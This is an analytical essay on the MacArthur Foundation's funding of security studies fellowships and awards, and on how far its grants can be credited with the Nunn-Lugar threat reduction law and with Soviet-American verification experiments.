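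In 1999 MacArthur gave the Council another $5.7 million for three years of training and research fellowships on "global security and cooperation". The old committee dissolved so that this program could replace it. Craig Calhoun, who became the Council's president that year, wrote in his foreword to Worcester's history that the program would focus on the institutions of international cooperation, including non-governmental organizations. The grant provided $1.9 million a year, more than any earlier round, so MacArthur changed the subject of the fellowships without cutting their funding.

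### Research and writing awards

The research and writing awards ran from 1986 to 2004. MacArthur made 661 of them, worth nearly $35 million in total, according to the foundation's *$1.9 Million Awarded for MacArthur Research and Writing Grants Competition* (2004). The average award was about $53,000, probably enough for one person to spend a year or so on a book.

In the last round, a single applicant could get up to $75,000 and a pair up to $100,000. MacArthur chose 26 projects from 492 proposals, or about one in nineteen. These awards averaged $73,000, well above the average for the whole period. Anyone in the world could apply, but the foundation set the subjects. The two subjects in 2004, neither specifically about nuclear weapons, were migration and refugees, and the effect of technological change on global security and sustainability.

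George Lopez, a peace studies scholar, told the MacArthur Foundation that the recipients included journalists, policymakers and activists, among them people who had created and led the Nuclear Freeze movement, the mass campaign of the early 1980s for both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Lopez gives no names or numbers, so we can't tell from his account what share of the awards went to activists and journalists. By 2004 the foundation described one aim of the competition as strengthening "the community of scholars" in the field, which sounds more academic than what Lopez remembers.

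The program supported one well-known activist, Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. Elaine Woo's 2005 obituary of Ruth Adams lists him among the individuals funded under Adams but doesn't say which kind of award he held. Through individual awards, the foundation could fund a campaigner's writing without funding the campaign itself.

Some recipients were far from the American debate. Vincent Maphai, who ran a program on social dynamics at South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council, was a visiting fellow at Stanford's security center in 1995. His essay in the *Journal of Democracy* came out of a larger project that the center and the research and writing program jointly funded.

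### $133 million to 655 recipients

Adams ran MacArthur's program for seven years, and Woo credits her with helping to distribute $133 million to 655 recipients. Those recipients are all the institutions and individuals that received money for any purpose while she was director. The figure is easy to confuse with the number of research and writing awards, 661, but MacArthur made many of those awards after she had left.

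The $133 million comes to $19 million a year, more than twice the $8.3 million a year that MacArthur first announced. The program must have grown quickly after its first three years, unless Woo's figure includes grants that the original announcement did not.

Dividing $133 million by 655 gives an average of about $203,000 per recipient, but few recipients can have received close to that amount. Grants ranged from the $3,500 that Cornell got for its survey of scientists to the $7.6 million that the Council got in 1990. If MacArthur made research and writing awards at a steady rate between 1986 and 2004, it had made roughly 210 of them by 1991, totaling about $11 million. Their holders would then have been around a third of all the recipients under Adams but received only about 8 percent of the money. The other recipients, mostly institutions, would have averaged more than $270,000.

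The 65 grants in a single round that the Los Angeles Times reported in January 1988 also averaged about $200,000, but they ranged from the big university fellowship grants to awards for individuals.

The word "recipient" also covers institutions that supported many people. The Council counts as one recipient, although its three grants in Adams's time came to $15.7 million, or 12 percent of everything she helped distribute, and it passed much of this on to fellows. Stanford and Columbia also count once each, however many students they supported. The average therefore makes a typical individual award look larger than it was, and the count of 655 leaves out most of the people the program paid. Estimating the cost of bringing one new person into the field would require counting fellows rather than grantees.

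### Who chose the people

The three kinds of support for individuals differed most in who did the choosing.

| | Institutional fellowship | SSRC fellowship | Research and writing award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | the university or center | a national committee of scholars | the foundation |
| Who could win one | mainly graduate students and researchers whom the center could host | doctoral students and holders of a doctorate, from many disciplines | anyone, including journalists and activists |
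| Main condition | work that suited the center's program | training in a new field | a project on the foundation's chosen subjects |
| Average cost | unknown for the 1987–88 grants | about $36,700 per planned award | about $53,000 per award |

A center has the best information about its candidates, because its staff may have taught an applicant for two years and will supervise the work. For the same reasons, it tends to favor people it already knows, whose interests suit its own. MIT News' *Grants offered for studies of transnational security* announced a competition run by MIT's own MacArthur-funded program, for summer internships in 1998 and fellowships in 1998–99. The program encouraged students from any discipline to apply, but they had to work on threats that came from abroad or needed a response across borders, such as refugee flows or ethnic conflict. MIT had agreed on that theme with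 the foundation, and the notice appeared in the university's own news service.

A national committee can compare a student at a famous center with one at a university that has no center. It favors people whose proposals impress scholars outside their specialty, and it is less likely to share the donor's exact purpose. In his 1994 essay, Stanley Heginbotham, the Council's vice president, described scholars like himself as trying to run programs on "scholarly criteria", independent of the changing priorities of governments and foundations. He observed that Cold War funders of research on foreign regions had generally tolerated recipients whose work had no identifiable connection to Cold War concerns. Some of that work took place in an atmosphere hostile to the national goals that had motivated the funding.

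The committee's independence from MacArthur's preferences was an advantage if the foundation wanted people to question the assumptions of deterrence, but a disadvantage if it wanted fewer warheads within ten years. A committee that judges on scholarly merit has no particular reason to prefer the applicant whose work an arms control negotiator could use.

When the foundation chose recipients itself, it could support people whom neither a center nor a scholarly committee would have picked, such as a reporter without a doctorate. It could also change the subjects from one round to the next. But the awards might reflect the tastes of a small staff, or go to people who were already famous, as Ellsberg was. The foundation also had to deal with every proposal, work it had left to the centers when it gave them core support. In the last research and writing round, it turned down 466 proposals and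 awarded $1.9 million.

Of these three arrangements, the national competition seems to best address the worry that established scholars would produce more scholars like themselves, mainly because of the training rule. A broad committee might still have chosen conventional people, but it could not easily have funded a conventional project for two years if the fellow had to learn a new field first. A center could have adopted the same rule for its institutional fellowships, but the stated purposes of the 1987–88 grants do not mention such a rule.

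Neither scheme bypassed the centers completely. Maphai's project needed money from Stanford as well as from the foundation. A doctoral student who won an SSRC fellowship still needed a dissertation supervisor, and in a field this small, the supervisor may well have worked at a center that MacArthur also funded.

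## What follow-up studies and histories say the program produced

Between 1985 and 1988, MacArthur funded more than 350 graduate students and 140 faculty members in peace and security studies, according to *The Renaissance of Security Studies* (Walt 1991), which cites an article by Benedict. This count supplies some of the information missing from the grant database. At the planned rate of 34 awards a year, the SSRC would have supported 136 people in those four years. Universities probably chose most of the others, which would mean that established scholars picked many of the newcomers whom Wiesner expected to challenge them.

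Walt also says MacArthur allocated $65 million for research in the area from 1984 to 1992. Woo's obituary of Ruth Adams gives about twice as much, $133 million, for her seven years as director. The figures may differ because Walt counted only research and Woo counted every grant.

### The review of fifteen years of fellows

Martin Malin and Robert Latham reviewed the SSRC fellows over the program's fifteen years, from 1985 to 2000. The Council made about 500 awards in that time if it kept to its first plan. They concluded that research had an impact when scholars combined it with practice and advocacy. On this view, a fellow who wrote a dissertation on refugee camps might have had an impact by also advising a relief agency, but publishing the dissertation alone would probably have changed little.

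This conclusion suggests a weakness in the design of the fellowships. The Council's rules required fellows to train in a new field, but there is no sign that they had to work with officials or campaigners. The research and writing awards, which were open to activists and journalists, fit the conclusion better. Benedict's later complaint that much of the knowledge MacArthur paid for stayed inside universities is also consistent with it.

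But Malin and Latham's conclusion may partly reflect which kinds of impact are easy to see. A reviewer can trace a fellow's advice to a ministry more easily than the influence of a book that changes how students think about deterrence, though the book may have just as much effect twenty years later, through people who never mention it. Fellows who took up advocacy may also have been more ambitious or better connected from the start. Latham had worked on the program's staff, so he was reviewing people his own organization had chosen. The review is therefore more useful as advice on how scholars can have influence than as a measure of the program's influence.

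### Foundation money in histories of the field

Walt, then a political scientist at the University of Chicago, divided the history of security studies into a "Golden Age" from 1955 to 1965, a decline, and a revival that began in the mid-1970s. One cause of the decline was that the first generation trained few successors, since the leading strategists' students tended to become consultants or government officials instead of professors. Fellowships could help with this problem, and Walt noted that many prominent younger scholars had spent part of their careers in foundation-funded programs.

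MacArthur, however, arrived about ten years into the revival. Walt thought new policy problems and unsolved puzzles had done most to start it. He also credited:

- the end of the Vietnam War, after which students could study military affairs without being ostracized
- worsening relations with the Soviet Union
- better public data on defense
- new journals
- the field's adoption of social science methods
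- money from foundations

He called the revival "over-determined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. In his account, the surge in foundation grants came after the revival had begun and sustained its growth. He gave Ford more credit than MacArthur because Ford's early support for university centers had been "essential in resurrecting the field".

Grant evaluators distinguish contribution, which means a grant helped bring about a result, from attribution, which means the result would not have happened without it. Walt's history supports the claim that MacArthur contributed to the field's revival. If other causes were enough to produce the revival, that is evidence against attribution, although the field might have been smaller without the foundation.

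The field was growing. Membership in the security section of the International Studies Association, a scholarly society, rose from 316 in 1980 to 683 in 1990, while the whole association grew from 1,892 members to about 3,000. The section's share rose from about 17 percent to 23 percent. But Walt's figures start more than four years before MacArthur's first grants, and President Reagan's arms buildup would have drawn scholars to the subject anyway.

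Walt thought foundations did the most good when they paid for "scholarly infrastructure", such as journals and research centers. One of his examples was MacArthur's support for the journal *International Security*. The foundation had just decided to end that support, and he warned that the decision threatened the health of the field unless other money could replace it. The journal is still publishing, so either someone else paid or it needed the grant less than Walt feared. The second explanation would fit what Harvard's staff said in 1985 about the center's endowment.

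*Renaissance in Security Studies?* (1991), a reply to Walt by the University of Illinois political scientist Edward Kolodziej, said the revival "would not have been possible without generous foundation support". Kolodziej gave the foundations more credit than Walt did, but Walt said much the same about Ford, and Kolodziej did not separate Ford's money from MacArthur's. On MacArthur alone, the dates support Walt, because the program announced its first grants in January 1985 and cannot have started a revival that was under way by 1976.

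Both men had ties to MacArthur that could have biased their accounts. Walt taught at a university that had MacArthur grants and thanked Benedict for useful discussions. MacArthur helped pay to publish Kolodziej's reply.

The Council's own history is more favorable but less informative. In his foreword to Worcester's history, Craig Calhoun, the Council's president, wrote that the peace and security committee had helped to "invigorate, transform and broaden" research, but he gave no evidence. He also treated the closing of some older committees as a sign of success, because universities and public funders had taken over funding their subjects. That is a fair test for the peace and security committee too, but it doesn't clearly pass, because another Council program, also funded by MacArthur, replaced it.

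### What grantees and former staff say

Testimony from grantees is weaker evidence. They can describe what a grant let them do, but they seldom know what would have happened without it, and they have reasons to speak well of the foundation.

The MacArthur Foundation has published several such accounts. Heather Williams directs a nuclear issues project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She said that a MacArthur grant to the center supported her doctoral work and that the foundation invested in young researchers who "didn't see a professional way forward". Bonnie Jenkins, who did research at Harvard with MacArthur support, became an under secretary of state responsible for arms control. Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer, another former grantee, leads a nuclear research project at the University of Oslo.

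Williams's account suggests that fellowships might work by keeping people who would otherwise leave the field. But MacArthur chose whom to quote, and with so many grants to choose from, it could have found a few distinguished careers even if the money had made no difference to anyone's chances. It includes no former fellows who left the field, whose accounts would be more informative. It also gives no dates for these grants, so some may have come long after the 1980s.

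Matthew Bunn, who runs Harvard's Managing the Atom project, made the largest claim when he said people are "in far less danger of being incinerated" because of MacArthur's investments. He may be right, but being a grantee doesn't put him in a position to know, and his project received a great deal of the foundation's money.

People in the field still value this kind of support. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2026 Bulletin* (2026) called postdoctoral positions "especially critical", in part because early-career scholars use them to learn how to connect research with policy debates. This fits Malin and Latham's conclusion, though it is a professional judgment rather than a measurement.

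### Whether outsiders changed the field

MacArthur wanted anthropologists, sociologists and other outsiders to change how security scholars thought. Latham's earlier survey suggests the Council did recruit them. Walt judged this effort to have had "more mixed results" than support for journals and centers. He approved of language training and teaching natural scientists about security. But he thought the foundations were wrong to see the field as intellectually poor, because it had included economists, physicists, psychologists and mathematicians from the start. He also doubted that anyone could master a new discipline in a year or two. In his view, progress had come mainly from security scholars who borrowed from other disciplines, and much less from outsiders who turned to security.

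Walt was judging the experiment early. The first SSRC fellows can't have started before 1985, and the postdoctoral fellows first had to complete a training year. An anthropologist who finished in 1987 had four years to write a book and influence anyone with it before Walt's article appeared in June 1991. Walt also acknowledged that such programs were a relatively small part of what foundations did, and that most of the recent funding had gone to established programs and topics. That weakens MacArthur's claim to have widened the field, even if the fellows did well.

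Kolodziej objected to Walt's definition of security studies as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force". Walt concentrated on war between states, and most of the work he counted belonged to realism, a school of thought in which states must look after their own security because no world government protects them. Kolodziej answered that this left out death squads in Latin America, guerrilla movements, civil wars and governments that terrorize their own people, and gave "a back seat" to anthropologists and sociologists. He would fully include a fellow who studied how an army controls villages, whereas Walt would barely include them.

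Kolodziej and Walt disagreed about what the money had done partly because they disagreed about what belonged in the field. Kolodziej wrote that foundation support had "broadened and deepened the interdisciplinary base of the field". Walt had warned that a definition broad enough to include pollution and child abuse would destroy the field's coherence. Kolodziej agreed that those subjects should stay out, so their main dispute was over violence inside states. Kolodziej seems to have been right to include it. Civil and ethnic wars became a central concern of the 1990s, and scholars who already studied the societies involved had much to contribute.

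This evidence suggests that the program widened the range of people who worked on security. It is much less clear that the outsiders it brought in changed the minds of the field's leading scholars. Walt was the kind of rising scholar they might have influenced, but six years after the first grants he wanted them to be "no more than a supplement".

### The later grants to Harvard

The argument that MacArthur's money narrowed thinking relies mostly on evidence from a later period. The research and writing awards had ended by 2005, while grants to a few well-known centers grew. Harvard's Managing the Atom project and the center that houses it had received about $20 million by 2021. Critics say the project worked mainly within Cold War theories of deterrence. If they are right, some of MacArthur's largest university grants supported the way of thinking that Adams and Benedict had set out to loosen.

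One reply is that much of the project's work is useful whether or not deterrence theory is correct; better locks on a uranium store, for example, protect people either way. The foundation can also point to its last $30 million of nuclear grants, committed between 2021 and 2023, which were partly meant to challenge deterrence theory. But MacArthur's decision to give its research network on rethinking deterrence to Managing the Atom did little to satisfy the critics. And if the theory still needed challenging almost forty years after the program began, the earlier grants had not displaced it.

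Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas have raised the broader problem of conflicts of interest in the funding of nuclear weapons research. A funder can affect what scholars conclude without censoring anyone. It can choose people who share its assumptions, and applicants can drop questions they expect it to dislike. The problem is most obvious when the donor makes weapons or belongs to a government that relies on them. Neither was true of MacArthur, so any bias would have come from the policy opinions of its staff and board.

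Heginbotham argued that Cold War aims had shaped the grants of private foundations as well as government programs, and that scholars who began their careers later took the resulting arrangements for granted and risked mistaking an old donor's priorities for "scholarly criteria". Scholars at a security center that Ford started in 1973 to train arms control experts might likewise keep treating arms control as the natural core of the subject long after everyone has forgotten why.

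The Council's mixed committee gave the SSRC fellowships some protection against this. A center that depends on one donor for large renewals has less protection, because its staff may learn what kind of proposal succeeds even if the donor never gives them instructions.

### Conservative critics

Critics on the right thought the foundations had strayed too far from traditional security. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World*, Devon Gaffney Cross, who ran a foundation in New York, argued that the leading donors rejected American national security in favor of what they called "global security". In her view, they wanted to shrink the US military and bind the country with treaties that other states might break. She reported that MacArthur's program awarded $27.5 million in 1997. That was about as much as the comparable Carnegie and W. Alton Jones Foundation programs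 combined, although her Jones figure was for 1998.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Philanthropy Roundtable's *Arms and the Foundation* extended the criticism to grants on the causes of terrorism, including $5 million from MacArthur. It objected that donors assumed poverty was the root cause of terrorism, although rich men led the terrorist groups and many of their followers came from the educated middle class. This revived the MacArthur board's old argument about weapons and the causes of war. The objection is a good one against a donor that has already decided on poverty, but weaker against one that pays scholars to investigate the causes. MacArthur's stated questions included what conditions give rise to terrorism.

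Cross was right that MacArthur had a political reputation. Walt, who was not an ally of hers, wrote that people in the field usually saw MacArthur and Carnegie as left-wing, Ford as centrist, and the Olin, Scaife and Smith Richardson foundations as right-wing. But her examples of bias were mostly advocacy groups, advertisements and a television series, and she linked few of them to MacArthur's money. She did not examine what the university centers published. In the year she cited, MacArthur also funded Stanford and Harvard's Preventive Defense Project. Its leaders, William Perry and Ashton Carter, did not see American power as the problem, and both had recently held senior Pentagon posts.

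Walt responded to worries about politics by arguing that several foundations with different views were funding many separate centers, so no single outlook had come to dominate. He was more concerned about the long run and wanted donors to judge scholarship by its quality alone. His argument depends on the number of donors and would be much weaker for a field that got most of its money from one foundation.

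Cross and the critics of the Harvard grants may both be partly right, because they looked at different recipients. A foundation can fund advocacy groups that want fewer weapons and also fund scholars who continue to refine the theory of how to threaten with them.

### Why no study isolates the program's effect

Nobody appears to have measured the program's effect, as distinct from what its grantees went on to do. This is hard mainly because the Council's committee and the centers tried to choose the applicants most likely to succeed. If they chose well, the fellows would have done better than other scholars even without the money. MacArthur also gave its largest first grants to universities that already led the field, so their later success is weak evidence that the grants helped.

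Walt's history and the testimony also lack a comparison group. A review of fellows can show that some became influential, but not how many similar people did so without a fellowship.

The number of funders makes it even harder to credit MacArthur with particular results. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's review of security donors in the 1990s had entries for at least nineteen, and many scholars drew on several of them. Avner Cohen spent eight years researching *Israel and the Bomb*, a history of Israel's nuclear program. According to the National Security Archive's page *Foundation Support*, the research began because of a MacArthur research and writing grant, but eight other foundations also supported it, and W. Alton Jones receives special thanks on the page. MacArthur could reasonably claim to have contributed to the book, but it could claim to have caused it only if Cohen would not have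 started with another funder's money. Any of the other eight foundations could also claim that he would not have finished without its support.

These problems are common in evaluations of fellowships. The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds, runs a senior fellowship in a closely related field and had made 253 awards by 2007. A National Research Council committee reviewed the program in *Assessing the United States Institute of Peace Jennings Randolph Senior Fellowship* (2008). The committee had the institute's data on applicants and surveyed former fellows and outside experts. Former fellows rated the program highly. More than two-thirds of the experts who responded knew at least one fellow, and 43 percent rated the fellowship's prestige at 4 or 5 out of 5.

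None of this measures an effect on anyone's career. The institute accepted an average of 11 percent of applicants, so it had turned away many people interested in the same subjects. The committee's surveys did not include them, and the committee could not locate some of the fellows. It recommended that the institute interview fellows as they left, collect their CVs and assess the fellowship's effect on their careers. These steps would help, but a CV can't show what a fellow would have done without the fellowship.

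### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

The Council could have measured the fellowship's effect better by following the applicants it nearly chose. If a committee ranks 200 applicants and can fund 34, the first is probably much stronger than the 150th, so comparing all winners with all losers would mostly measure the committee's judgment. But the applicants ranked 30th and 38th are probably very similar, and small accidents, such as a committee member's absence, decide which of them gets the award. If those just above the line later do better than those just below it, the fellowship is the likely reason.

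The Council would have had to keep each year's rankings for such a study and trace both groups ten or twenty years later. It could have recorded whether they still worked on security, what they published, and whether they had served in government or campaigned. To test MacArthur's particular aim, it could also have checked whether the narrow winners were more likely than the other group to draw on a second discipline.

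The program was large enough for a study to detect a big effect. Taking the ten applicants closest to the selection cutoff on each side every year for fifteen years would give two groups of 150. If 60 percent of the narrow winners and 40 percent of the narrow losers still worked on security ten years later, the gap of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. A 10-point gap would be too small to distinguish from chance.

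Money from other funders would have reduced the measured effect. If half of the applicants who narrowly missed the fellowship had found equivalent money elsewhere, perhaps from a center that MacArthur also supported, a true effect of 20 points would have appeared as a gap of 10. The foundation would still have learned what its fellowship added in a field with other sources of money, but the comparison would have understated what funding in general does for a young scholar.

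The comparison would also apply only to people near the cutoff. It could not show whether the best fellows needed the award or whether fellows influenced colleagues who never applied. It would not work for the grants to the centers either, because there were too few universities and MacArthur did not choose them by ranking a large pool of similar applicants.

The research and writing awards offered a second chance, since some of the hundreds of proposals that the foundation turned down must have come very close to winning. The Council published its winners' names in its newsletter, so a researcher could still trace many of them. To find the losers' names and the committee's rankings of them, a researcher would need the files of the Council and the foundation, if anyone kept them.

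## What case histories show about influence on nuclear policy

Comparing applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed it can show whether the fellowship changed careers, but not whether scholars changed a law. Congress decided what to do about Soviet nuclear weapons only once, so there is no vote without the scholars' involvement to compare it with. Researchers can instead trace the steps from the grant to the people it paid, their idea, and the officials who acted on it, and ask what else might have led to the same decision. Few people have done this carefully. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, describes the effect of foundations on policy as "poorly documented and understudied".

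MacArthur's strongest claim concerns Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American program to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. In a conversation with Stephanie Platz and Angela Schlater of MacArthur's staff, Kennette Benedict described it as one of the biggest policy successes "to which MacArthur's grantmaking contributed", without claiming that the grants caused it.

### The twelve days before the Nunn-Lugar vote

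In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials held President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest for three days in a failed coup. The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons in what would soon be four separate states. Soon afterward, Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, attended an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest. A participant invited him to Moscow, where he met Gorbachev, and he came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under control.

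Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent House committee, proposed spending defense money on humanitarian aid and on storing and dismantling the weapons. The White House gave them little support, and many members of Congress saw the plan as foreign aid to an old enemy. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on November 13. Twelve days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower measure that Nunn proposed with Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana.

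*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) gathers the participants' accounts of what happened in between. On November 19 David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought three scholars to meet Nunn and Lugar: Ashton Carter of Harvard, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of Brookings. Carter briefed the senators on *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study he and his Harvard colleagues had just finished. It explained how Soviet control of the weapons could break down under revolution, secession or civil chaos, and it recommended an American assistance program. The senators' aides were already working on a similar plan, and after the meeting Carter stayed behind with three of the aides to draft the bill.

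Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators to breakfast to hear the same briefing. Carter recalled in the US Department of Defense's *Remarks at the 25th Anniversary of the Cooperative Threat Reduction* that his assistant, Laura Holgate, had flown the analysis to Washington the night before. Several senators who had opposed the first plan now agreed that the money was an investment in American security. President Bush signed the law on December 12, about two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

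The accounts agree that Carter gave the briefing but differ on small points. Carter and Perry later put the Senate vote on November 28, which was Thanksgiving Day, while a National Defense University case study gives November 25. The accounts also differ on whether the first meeting was in Nunn's office or Lugar's.

### Carnegie's money and MacArthur's

| Step | Who did it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
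| Early work on cooperative security, the idea that states are safer when they restrain their forces jointly | Steinbruner and colleagues at Brookings | MacArthur, Carnegie and W. Alton Jones |
| *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (1991) | Carter's team at Harvard | Carnegie |
| Research on the Soviet military industry | Perry's team at Stanford | Carnegie |
| Cooperative Security Consortium | Brookings, Harvard, Stanford, the Carnegie Endowment and a Moscow institute | Carnegie, and in one account MacArthur too |
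| Seminars for members of Congress | Aspen Institute | MacArthur and Carnegie |
| Senators' trip to Russia and Ukraine, March 1992 | Nunn, Lugar and two other senators, with Carter, Perry and Hamburg | Carnegie |

Jane Wales divides the credit most carefully, in *Advancing Stability in an Era of Change*. She had run the relevant program at Carnegie and had also worked for the W. Alton Jones Foundation. She credits all three foundations with supporting Steinbruner's early work, but only Carnegie with supporting the consortium that applied it to the spread of weapons. Pasic also names Carnegie alone. Scott Kohler, in a case study that Soskis quotes, says that MacArthur supported the consortium as well. The accounts may differ only in how they classify MacArthur's money, since Brookings organized the consortium and MacArthur was funding Brookings at the time.

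The evidence that Carnegie funded the Harvard study is clearer than the evidence that MacArthur did. Carter said in 2016 that Carnegie had funded him and Perry. The Commonwealth Club, a California forum whose president had helped run the threat reduction program, says the Harvard and Stanford team got its money from private donors, "primarily" Carnegie. Soskis credits both foundations in his own summary, but the accounts he quotes specifically about the study's funding name only Carnegie. Carnegie Corporation of New York says it paid for the task force behind the study through grants to Brookings, which may be why the two foundations' contributions are hard to separate.

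MacArthur's largest documented contribution was a five-year, $5 million grant to Brookings in 1989, five times as much as any of the university fellowship grants of 1987 and 1988. Brookings reported that it had made the purposes of MacArthur's effort "integral to our research planning", so the foundation seems to have influenced both what the scholars studied and how many of them there were. But Brookings is a think tank, not a university. MacArthur's support for the centers at Harvard and Stanford may have paid for colleagues or students who helped Carter and Perry, but none of these accounts traces *Soviet Nuclear Fission* to those grants.

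Benedict also points to papers and books on cooperative security that Carter, Perry, Steinbruner and Janne Nolan published with MacArthur's money. *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*, a joint statement by Carter, Perry and Steinbruner, came out in 1992, so it can't have persuaded senators who voted in 1991, although the three had presumably been discussing the idea for some time.

### A meeting "around 1992"

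Benedict recalls that MacArthur-supported experts began talking to Nunn and Lugar about cooperative security "around 1992", at a gathering that was part of a program to introduce congressional leaders to international security. She says the conversation laid the foundation for Cooperative Threat Reduction. But the law that established Cooperative Threat Reduction was signed in December 1991, so a conversation that began in 1992 can't have led to it.

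She may have the year wrong. According to Wales, MacArthur and Carnegie supported seminars of this kind, which former Senator Dick Clark convened at the Aspen Institute, and the Budapest conference that Nunn attended in August 1991 was also an Aspen Institute event. If it was one of Clark's seminars, MacArthur helped pay for the conference that led Nunn to Moscow, which gives the foundation a better claim than the one it makes. However, none of the participants Soskis quotes makes this connection.

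Benedict could also be thinking of March 1992, when four senators toured Russia and Ukraine with Carter, Perry and Hamburg. The trip affected the program, because Nunn and Lugar came home and won authority to spend money on converting defense factories, cleaning up military sites and housing displaced missile officers. But both senators credited Carnegie with funding the trip.

The scholars already knew Senators Nunn and Lugar by November 1991. Hamburg recalled in an oral history that both senators already served with him, Perry and Steinbruner on a committee about the spread of weapons. One of Carter's former staff later said that without these "established prior relationships" the research might never have reached the legislators. MacArthur helped pay for the kind of meetings that build such relationships, so it plausibly contributed in this way, even if nobody can date Benedict's gathering.

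### What Nunn might have done without the study

After one plan failed, senators heard a briefing and then passed a similar plan. The briefing's effect is hard to isolate because other things changed in the same few weeks. Lugar gave the bill Republican support, and the sponsors narrowed it. Four Soviet visitors also came to Washington between late October and mid-November to ask for help. One of them, Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister for atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its weapons. Lugar suggested in 1999 that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law.

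In *Politics and the Bomb*, Kutchesfahani treats the experts behind the law as an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share knowledge and promote a policy based on it. In an earlier thesis, she argued that the Soviet visitors had helped change the question from one of humanitarian aid to one of national security. Soskis was not convinced, because American researchers had been making the security argument too. Still, the visitors offered evidence that the Harvard study could not, since a request from a Soviet minister was a good sign that Moscow would let Americans help with its most secret weapons.

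Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Congress was days from its recess, so another failure would probably have meant waiting until 1992. It is hard to say how much that delay would have mattered. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in the 1990s that the program had done "relatively little" and had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy. If the program was slow to spend its money on the weapons, a law passed a few months later might have achieved nearly as much. But because the law passed when it did, the United States had an offer ready when Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus became independent with nuclear weapons on their soil.

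The Harvard center supplied a team that could describe the whole Soviet system of nuclear control within three months of the coup. Carter had worked on the American equivalent at the Pentagon a decade earlier. An independent analyst could have given the same warning but would have struggled to document it so fully. A disarmament group would have struggled to reassure nervous senators, who needed advice from people with a record in defense because critics were already calling the plan aid to the Soviet military. The centers also supplied the program's managers. Perry became Secretary of Defense, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for it. A think tank such as Brookings could probably have done much of this too.

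It is reasonable to give Carnegie limited credit for the law, which would probably have come later without the study and Hamburg's meeting. One of the bill's backers called Carnegie's role "indispensable" in an account published by NTI, the nuclear security nonprofit that Nunn later co-founded. But Soskis left open whether Harvard's scholars could have done some of the research with their university's own money, and their center did have Ford's endowment.

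The evidence shows only that MacArthur contributed to the law. Without its grants, Brookings would have had less money for the early work on cooperative security, but would still have had Carnegie's support and its own endowment. Hamburg could still have arranged the meeting. Kohler, who gives MacArthur more credit than most, wrote that drawing a straight line from the two foundations' grants to the law would be "a gross oversimplification".

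### How many warheads the program removed

By December 2009, according to Lugar's figures, the program had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 32 submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up their nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *Nonproliferation* puts American spending on the program at about $7.2 billion from 1992 to 2005. These results largely answer Cato's early complaint.

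MacArthur's figures are much larger. Benedict says the program led to the deactivation of more than 28,000 strategic warheads in Russia and 13,000 in the United States. The figure for Russia can't be right if the Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds in 1991, especially as Russia still has thousands. The foundation also quotes her saying "the result of this" was a fall from 68,000 warheads to about 12,700. The 7,514 warheads account for only about 14 percent of that fall. Much of the rest came from treaties and decisions that Washington and Moscow made for their own reasons, and the decline began before Nunn-Lugar.

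A foundation that takes credit for the whole decline in warheads therefore overstates its influence in two ways. It attributes too much of the decline to the law, and it assumes that its own grants got the law passed.

### Verification by American and Soviet scientists

MacArthur also paid for scientists to show that governments could check each other's compliance with arms control agreements. From the mid-1980s it joined Carnegie and W. Alton Jones in supporting a group of American and Soviet scientists who developed arms control options for Gorbachev. All three foundations also supported experiments by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

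The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly because it believed the Soviet Union could cheat with small underground explosions. In 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put seismometers near both countries' test sites, where they could detect much smaller explosions than instruments in another country could. American seismologists were working in Kazakhstan within months. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing and wanted Washington to do the same, so he had good reason to let them in.

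A cruise missile with a nuclear warhead can look just like one with conventional explosives, which made it hard to see how a treaty could limit only the nuclear ones. To address this problem, the NRDC and the Academy brought American physicists aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, where they placed a radiation detector on a missile's launch tube. The detector identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 by the characteristic energies of their gamma rays. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland and his colleagues published the results in *Science* in 1990. The method worked at close range, though shielding could have hidden the warhead.

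The MacArthur Foundation dates the mission to 1987 and says its goal was "joint measurements of possible nuclear weapons tests". The *Slava* measurements took place in July 1989 and used a detector on a launch tube to measure a warhead, not a test. MacArthur has probably confused the voyage with the seismic project, which was under way in 1987. The 1987 date could instead be the year of the grant, but that would not explain the mention of tests.

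John Holdren, a scientist who served on MacArthur's board, said of the voyage, "I don't think anyone else would have funded it." He also thought it was possible only because of earlier contacts between American and Soviet scientists. He may be right about the funding for that trip, but two other foundations were already supporting the NRDC's work on verification, so it could have asked them.

University scientists supplied much of the expertise for these experiments, but the NRDC, an advocacy group, made the agreements with the Soviet Academy. The NRDC could openly try to prove the US government wrong, which would have been awkward for a university center that hoped to advise it. MacArthur gave advocacy groups almost nothing in its first round of funding, yet one of the examples it is proudest of came from supporting one.

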